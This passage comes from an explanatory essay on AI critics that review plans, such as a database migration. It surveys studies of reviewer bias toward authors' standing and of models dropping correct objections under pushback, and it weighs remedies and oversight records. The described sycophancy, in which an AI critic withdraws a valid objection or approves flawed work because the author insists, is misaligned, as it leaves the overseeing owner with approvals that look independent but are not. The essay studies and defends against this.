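Any cue also had little room to affect Alharbi's scores, because with the text alone, both models gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, whether human reviewers had given the group 3.4 or 6.8. Author identity didn't significantly change how many of 145 planted errors the models found, which is more relevant to plan review. An instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised the share found from 12.1% to 22.2%.

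| Critics | Material | Effect of the author's high standing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Howell and colleagues) | Ten published papers | Scores 0.6–1.0% higher |
| Two open models (Alharbi) | 165 submissions | Scores 0.7–0.8% higher; no significant change in errors found |
| Five open models (Shahriar and colleagues) | C and C++ code | Recall 18–24 points lower on average |
| Three commercial models (Shahriar and colleagues) | C and C++ code | Recall between 4 points lower and 4 points higher |

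The effects were probably larger in code review because the reviewers had to choose between "safe" and "vulnerable" and could barely tell which was right, so a small influence could reverse the verdict. The papers in Howell and colleagues' study had already passed peer review at a leading journal and were far from the threshold for rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline work.

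### Bias or useful information?

A critic that takes the author's standing into account isn't necessarily making a mistake. If senior engineers really do write fewer flawed plans, their plans start with a lower probability of a flaw:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose a critic finds something suspicious that is twice as common in flawed plans as in sound ones. If 10% of the author's plans are flawed, the chance that this plan is flawed rises to 18%. If 40% are flawed, it rises to 57%. The same evidence could then justify approving one author's plan and rejecting another's.

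Shahriar and colleagues argue that their models were not using the information about the author sensibly. A junior author might justify a closer look, but a closer look at sound code should not produce more false alarms. This argument is convincing if the critic can tell whether the code is sound by reading more carefully. A critic that remains unsure has some reason to rely on the author's record, and doing so raises recall and false alarms together. But that uncertainty can't justify the 24-point effect of a reputation for efficient code.

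People show a similar mixture of bias and reasonable inference. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of receiving strong pushback than junior engineers. In the paper's own experiment, people rated identical code attributed to engineers with different job titles. By a rough estimate, bias could account for about a third of the difference at Google. The rest may reflect real differences in the engineers' code and tasks.

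Even if an author's standing is informative, the critic usually shouldn't take it into account. The shop's owner already knows who wrote the migration. If the critic approves the plan partly because a senior engineer wrote it, the owner counts the engineer's seniority twice and mistakes the approval for independent support.

### Machine-written papers

An author's style remains in the text after the name is removed. In a simulation by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), *LLM-REVal*, AI reviewers compared 100 human-written research papers with machine-written papers on the same topics. The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one in 26%. The reviewers accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were 6.21 and 5.94, and the threshold for acceptance was 6, so a small difference in scores changed many decisions.

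Human judges disagreed with the AI reviewers. In 15 pairs, they preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3% of the time. This is a small sample, and Li and colleagues chose the pairs where the AI reviewers' scores differed most. But the machine-written papers had another serious weakness, because the researchers saved time by having the model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them.

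DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers in the main experiment, so self-preference could explain part of the pattern. It can't explain all of it, because reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern. Style seems to matter too. When a language model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The polishing was supposed to preserve the content, but it may also have made the arguments clearer, in which case some of the increase was deserved.

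Human-written papers whose abstracts contained more words about risks, bias or limitations tended to score lower. This is only a correlation, but a similar tendency in a critic of plans would be harmful, because an author who wrote "this step can't be undone" could get a worse score than one who left it out.

### What the critic should see

Hiding the author's name and confidence is easy, and it is probably more reliable than telling the critic to ignore them. The accuracy prompt in Naveed and Fain's test reduced the effect of the user's opinion but did not remove it. Hiding the name can also fail. GPT-4o-mini recognised who had really written six of the ten papers Howell and colleagues used, apparently from earlier versions in its training data, so the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts as well.

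Hiding everything the author wrote about the plan would go too far. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing the description of a code change restored detection in all the cases where the description had misled the reviewer, but they also point out that descriptions convey the developer's intent, which may not be obvious from the code. Without any description, a critic might not know that the shop wants international phone numbers, and so couldn't tell whether the migration achieves that goal.

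It seems better to edit the author's note one statement at a time:

| Statement in the note | What to give the critic | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We need every number in international format" | The statement | It defines success |
| "There is no backup" | The statement | It makes the deletion in step 5 irreversible |
| "The script passed our checks" | The checks and their results | The critic can see what they covered |
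| "Our senior engineer wrote it" | Nothing | The owner can take this into account |
| "I'm confident that it's safe" | Nothing | It gives the critic nothing to verify |

If nobody can separate facts from reassurance in advance, the program could request two reviews. The critic would first see only the plan, its purpose and its known constraints. It would then read the full note and report which objections the new information resolves, and why. None of these studies tested this procedure, and it takes an extra model call. But it would leave a record of the first verdict, so the owner could see whether the mention of a backup or of a senior engineer led the critic to withdraw its objection to step 5.

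## Does a critic keep a correct objection when the author disputes it?

Suppose a critic correctly objects that step 5 of the phone-number migration deletes the only copy of the original numbers before step 6 compares them with the new ones. The author replies, "I have run fifty of these, it is fine." The critic apologises, withdraws the objection and approves the plan.

The plan has not changed, and the reply doesn't address step 5 or step 6. Pushback is a reply that disputes an objection. When pushback moves the critic from a correct position to a wrong one, as it did here, the change is a regressive flip. A progressive flip is a change from a wrong position to a correct one. If the critic had instead raised the false alarm about step 3, the author could have pointed out that the step skips edited rows, and the critic should then have withdrawn the objection.

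### What a flip rate hides

Many studies of pushback report a single flip rate, the share of cases in which the model changes its position. Suppose authors dispute 100 objections, of which 60 are correct and 40 are mistaken:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken objections withdrawn | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Correct objections withdrawn | 4 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |

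Critic A listens to good replies and resists bad ones, and Critic B does the opposite. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, use a measure that separates them:

correction rate = share of mistaken positions given up − share of correct positions given up

This difference is 83 percentage points for Critic A and −50 for Critic B. It has the same form as Youden's J, where withdrawing a correct objection counts as a false alarm.

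In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a short conversation with a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then asked for the answer again. A matched control left out only the pushback. Without such a control, a flip rate also counts answers that would have changed without pushback. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when it was simply asked again.

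On the arithmetic problems, which six of the models received, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones under pressure. The difference was 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, and 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Sonnet usually redid the sum when challenged. It wrote out a new calculation in 70–91% of its replies under four of the six polite forms of pushback, compared with 15% without pushback, and at least 85% of the recalculated replies were right.

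When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When its reply showed no new calculation, it switched to the user's answer 98% of the time. Anyone choosing a critic only by how often it changed its answers would mark down both models, although only Haiku was giving way to pressure.

Whether a model changes its verdict also depends on the kind of pushback. Huang and Zhang used 240 short moral stories, for which they assumed no correct verdict, and compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who only disputed the model's. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 percentage points under an opposing opinion and 5 under a mild dispute, while Haiku 4.5's moved by 13 under an opposing opinion and 22 under a mild dispute.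 Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not measurably move under either. A critic that keeps its objection when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still drop it when the author says the plan is fine.

Models were also much easier to sway when they were unsure. An opposing opinion shifted their answers about 40 points more on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than on stories where they all agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on its ten most uncertain stories, compared with 26 over the whole set. This suggests that a critic of the migration would most readily drop objections it can't settle from the text, such as a suspicion that another program still reads the old column.

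### Rebuttals in peer review

None of the pushback experiments covered here involved objections to a plan. The closest evidence comes from scientific peer review, where the critic writes objections and the author answers them, but the work being reviewed is already finished.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that had rejected a quarter of them. After each review, a program answered the model's criticisms with a confident rebuttal that offered no new evidence, and the model scored the paper again on a scale from 0 to 10.

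Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none. The average increase was 0.42 points for Gemini and 0.65 for GPT 5.1, and rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones. Half a point can matter, since a smaller average difference changed many decisions in the simulated conference described by Li and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues report no control in which the model scored the paper again without a rebuttal. Random variation can't explain the result, because it would have lowered some scores, but models may raise their scores whenever they reconsider. The experiment also included no sound rebuttal, so it doesn't show whether a good argument would have raised the scores more than an empty one. Nobody checked which of the original criticisms were correct, so some of the increases may have been deserved.

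*ReviewerToo* has an answer key, though a noisy one, in the conference's own decisions. Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b review 1,963 ICLR submissions in several roles, each with its own priorities. The same model also played the author and wrote one rebuttal to all the reviews, after which the reviewers could respond. These are the results for the three strongest roles, before and after the rebuttal:

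| Reviewer's role | Rejects papers that ICLR rejected | Rejects papers that ICLR accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 68.4% → 44.5% | 24.0% → 12.0% | 0.44 → 0.33 |
| Teacher, who values clarity | 88.8% → 49.8% | 51.3% → 23.7% | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Experimentalist | 87.1% → 48.5% | 54.6% → 26.5% | 0.33 → 0.22 |

(The paper labels the underlying figures as false-positive and false-negative rates. They average to the recall it reports elsewhere, so they are almost certainly the shares of accepted and rejected papers that the reviewer judged correctly.)

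The rebuttals made all three reviewers worse at telling good papers from bad. On net, the reviewers withdrew 50–54% of their mistaken rejections and 35–44% of their correct ones, so an author with a better paper had a slightly better chance of changing the verdict. J still fell because the reviewers had made far more correct rejections than mistaken ones, and so had more of them to withdraw.

Sahu and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation, and it probably contributed. However, the rebuttals had to cite the reviews or the literature, and they could promise further experiments or a code release. A reviewer who accepts such a promise may be too generous, but isn't simply yielding to the author's confidence.

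### The same argument as a reply and as a comparison

A critic may withdraw an objection because of the content of the author's argument or because the author contradicted it. Kim and Khashabi separated these two causes by giving models the same argument in two settings.

Eight models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, and each answer was then paired with a conflicting one from another model. The model's own answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the other model's answer was right in the rest. In one setting, the model received the other model's reasoning as a user's reply. In the other, it saw the question and both answers in a new conversation and chose the more accurate one.

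| Model | Right answers given up, reply → comparison | Wrong answers given up, reply → comparison | Correction rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% → 22.3% | 45.6% → 41.1% | 18.1 → 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% → 13.4% | 49.0% → 39.7% | 25.5 → 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% → 16.3% | 48.1% → 39.7% | 27.3 → 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% → 56.1% | 80.3% → 73.6% | 13.8 → 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% → 35.7% | 46.6% → 54.5% | 19.8 → 18.8 |
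| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% → 43.4% | 91.6% → 69.7% | 11.3 → 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% → 25.7% | 80.6% → 55.6% | 31.0 → 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% → 35.5% | 89.1% → 71.3% | 22.4 → 35.8 |

Seven of the eight models gave up fewer right answers, and also fewer wrong ones, when they compared the arguments side by side. The average correction rate rose from 21.1 to 24.6 points, which Kim and Khashabi count in favour of the comparison, but the whole gain came from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. The average for the other six models stayed at about 22.5 points. The comparison therefore made most models harder to persuade without making them better at recognising which side was right.

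Kim and Khashabi also varied what the user's reply contained. These are averages over the eight models, where C stands for the conflicting answer:

| The user's reply | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up | Correction rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request to assess an answer, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| The same with half of the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
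| The same with no reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| A short remark on where the two arguments part ways | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

Adding an argument for a wrong answer nearly tripled the share of right answers that models gave up, from 16.4% to 45.2%. An author who explains at length why a dangerous step is safe will therefore persuade a critic more often than one who only says it is. But arguments for right answers also worked better than bare assertions, and among the formal replies, the correction rate was highest when the reasoning was complete. The quality of the reasoning also had some effect. In 319 sampled pairs that Gemini 2.5 Flash graded out of 25, the user's argument scored on average 0.9 points higher than the model's own when the model gave way, and 2.6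 points lower when it didn't.

The most persuasive reply gave no reason. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style, but the prompts differed in more than tone, so tone may not explain the result.

Only the formal requests told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, and "should be" can read as an instruction. GPT-4.1 gave up about 10% of its right answers both after the formal reply without reasoning and after "Are you sure?", but 47% after "The answer should be C." For that model, at least, bluntness mattered more than informality, and "It is fine" is similarly blunt.

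### Does claimed expertise add anything?

The migration's author also claimed experience. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested claims like this on seven small models (roughly seven billion parameters each). Before the model answered an exam question, the user said they believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate learner or an expert such as a professor, the claimed level of expertise changed a model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4%.

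The researchers also found that two of the models had largely overlapping internal representations of users who claimed different levels of expertise, which suggests that these models barely encoded the difference. Grammatical person had a clearer effect, since "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe".

In other experiments, the author's apparent status affected the critic's judgment. In *When AI reviews science*, adding a sentence saying a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its score by 0.72 points, while adding one saying it came from a world-leading laboratory raised it by 0.25. The open models in Shahriar and colleagues' code reviews also caught fewer vulnerabilities in code attributed to a senior engineer.

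The difference may come from whose credentials they were. In the reviews, they belonged to the maker of the work, whose record is a rough clue to the quality the model had to estimate. In the exam questions, they belonged to a person whose opinion already swayed the models most of the time, so a title could add less. Huang and Zhang cite a 2026 paper by Kumar and Chopra that makes a similar distinction in its subtitle, "Source deference and user agreement are not interchangeable." Model size may also matter, because larger models might represent expertise more clearly.

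None of these claims of authority came in reply to an objection. If the exam results carry over to such replies, the author's "it is fine" would be the main reason a critic drops a correct objection, and "fifty of these" would add little.

The fifty earlier runs would be some evidence if the author could show that they used the same script and that somebody checked the numbers afterwards. But deleting the originals does visible harm only when the conversion has damaged some numbers, so the fifty shops may simply never have needed their originals. A critic should ask whether that is so before it withdraws the objection.

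### Why models give way

When a critic drops a correct objection, researchers often blame preference training, which teaches a model to write replies that people prefer. This explanation is plausible because people often prefer well-written replies that agree with them, as do models trained on their choices.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested it on three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The models answered questions about mathematics and medicine, and GPT-5.5 wrote increasingly elaborate rebuttals, from a simple contradiction to one with citations. The table shows the rate of regressive flips after each stage:

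| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The models already gave up correct answers about half the time before preference training, which lowered that rate in two of them and raised it by about three points in the third. Supervised fine-tuning isn't clearly the cause either, since all three models had higher rates after pretraining than after fine-tuning. But in SmolLM3, an intermediate stage between the two lowered the rate to 24.5%, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it.

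The high rates after pretraining are hard to interpret because a model that has only been pretrained has not learned to hold a conversation, and its answers may change for reasons unrelated to the user. Huang and Zhang's comparison of earlier tests lists no matched control for SycEval, the benchmark used here, so the table's rates combine concessions to the user with ordinary instability in the model's answers.

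Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and that larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those larger models had themselves gone through preference training, so it could have influenced the small models earlier than the table suggests. Preference training doesn't seem necessary for a model to give way, but a badly chosen reward can evidently increase the tendency. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

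*When Truth Is Overridden* looks for the cause inside trained models. Llama 3.1 8B normally developed a preference for the correct answer in its middle and later layers, the successive stages of computation that turn a prompt into a reply. When the user had stated a wrong belief, that preference never became strong, and the model began to favor the user's answer at about layer 19. The model received the user's opinion before it answered, so a critic that has already written down its objection may behave differently.

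Giving way on a fact may also be a different process from giving way on an opinion. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it had given in. In Gemma 3 12B, a classifier trained on factual disputes also worked well on disputes about opinions, with an AUROC of 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.91 on facts to 0.61 on opinions, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

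A dispute about a plan usually involves both fact and judgement. The critic and the author may disagree about whether step 5 deletes the originals, which is a fact, or about whether the shop can accept that risk, which is partly a judgement. A remedy tested only on facts could leave a critic like Llama just as likely to drop its judgement of the risk.

### Can a fresh critic settle the dispute?

The simplest remedy to build is a new conversation in which a critic sees the plan, the objection and the reply side by side, and decides whether the objection stands. Kim and Khashabi recommend this approach and are the only researchers discussed here who measured its effect on both correct and incorrect objections. Their results show that it also prevents justified withdrawals, so its value depends on how many of the disputed objections are correct.

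GPT-4.1 gives a convenient example. Suppose an author disputes 100 objections and the critic behaves as GPT-4.1 did on the exam questions:

| | 80 of 100 objections are correct | 40 of 100 objections are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the same conversation | 19 correct and 10 mistaken objections withdrawn | 9 correct and 29 mistaken objections withdrawn |
| Comparison in a new conversation | 11 correct and 8 mistaken objections withdrawn | 5 correct and 24 mistaken objections withdrawn |

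If most of the disputed objections are correct, the comparison is clearly better, because it saves eight correct objections and keeps only two mistaken ones. If most are mistaken, it saves four correct objections and keeps five mistaken ones. The two procedures perform equally well when about 48% of the disputed objections are correct, assuming that losing a correct objection is as harmful as keeping a mistaken one. For a migration without a backup, losing a correct objection is far worse, which favours the comparison even if the critic raises many false alarms.

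These rates come from exam questions and from models released in 2024 and 2025. The side-by-side judge was the same model that had given the first answer. A different model might help when the original critic can't tell a sound reply from a merely plausible one, but these experiments didn't include one.

### Withdrawing only on new evidence

A stricter rule would let a critic withdraw an objection only if the author's reply contains something new and relevant to it. None of these studies tested such a rule, but some of their results suggest how to write one.

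Asking the author for reasons is not enough, because models gave up more right answers when a wrong reply came with reasoning. The rule has to ask for something the critic or a program can check:

| The author's reply | What it adds | What the critic should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I have run fifty of these, it is fine" | A claim about other migrations | Keep the objection and ask whether anyone checked the numbers |
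| "Step 6 is only a formality" | An opinion about the step | Keep the objection |
| "I made a backup this morning and restored it as a test" | A fact that a program can verify | Verify the backup, then withdraw |
| "I have moved the comparison before the deletion" | A different plan | Read the new plan, then withdraw |

The rule must also let the critic withdraw an objection when the author points to something it overlooked. If the critic warns about step 3 and the author replies that the step skips edited rows, the critic should withdraw the warning even though this is already in the plan and the reply adds no new fact. A rule that accepts only outside evidence would prevent this progressive flip.

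Sonnet 4.6's behaviour on the arithmetic problems suggests a practical version, in which the critic would have to repeat the check that led to its objection and write out the result before changing its position. For step 5, it would list which copies of the numbers exist after each step and check whether step 6 still has anything to compare. If the originals are still missing, the critic would keep its objection, however confident the author is. This should let the critic withdraw an objection when there is good reason to, but a critic that repeats its own mistake will also keep a mistaken objection.

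Writing out the check in the original objection might also help. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 an earlier answer, either with its full derivation or as a result alone. Pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 4–6 percentage points with the derivation and by 17–32 points without it. But a derivation with a planted error also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer it led to. In another set of problems, the researchers could not confirm that derivations protected correct answers, and for Haiku 4.5 the effect reversed when the user stated the opposite answer. Regardless, a detailed objection is easier for an author or owner to check, so there is little reason not to ask for one.

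### Training a critic to hold its ground

Training a critic never to give way is easy, but training it to give way at the right times is much harder. This problem appears in the titles of two 2026 papers that Huang and Zhang cite: *Sycophancy suppression can impair rational updating* and *Conformity mitigations in large language models lie on a single resistance–receptivity frontier*. If such a frontier exists, a method that makes a critic better at resisting bad replies also makes it worse at accepting good ones.

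Baez and colleagues tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes its reply and requires no retraining. With one pattern for all disputes, Llama gave in on as few as 11% of disputes about facts and 14% of disputes about opinions while still writing usable replies. With separate patterns for facts and opinions, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%.

In the factual conversations, however, the user was always wrong. A model that rejected every reply would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't show whether steering also prevents justified changes of mind. Researchers face the same problem whenever they judge a remedy only by regressive flips. A fair test would need some disputes in which the author is right, and separate measures of how often the critic withdraws correct and mistaken objections.

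Yang and colleagues argue that prevention should start with the data used for pretraining and fine-tuning. Sahu and colleagues suggest special instructions for reviewers who read rebuttals. Neither group tested its proposal.

### Keeping a record for the person who approves the plan

If the owner of the shop sees only the final verdict, they won't see an objection the critic withdrew, and they may not notice that the critic gave in. Bo and colleagues had 24 students debug machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one built to support their misconceptions and one built to correct them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% said they had noticed no difference, and the students rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable.

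The program could instead keep every withdrawn objection, together with the author's reply and the critic's reason for withdrawing, and show them to the owner before approval. No study discussed here has measured whether owners would read such a record or catch more flaws because of it. Unlike the other remedies, this one doesn't block any withdrawals, justified or not. The owner would have to spend time reading the record, and more time if the critic raises more false alarms, because many of the withdrawn objections will have been mistaken. Listing only objections withdrawn without new evidence would keep the record short.

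The entry for the migration would record that step 5 deletes the only copy of the original numbers before step 6 checks the new ones, that the author cited fifty earlier runs, and that the critic withdrew its objection without checking anything. The owner could then ask why step 6 can't come before step 5, even without understanding databases.
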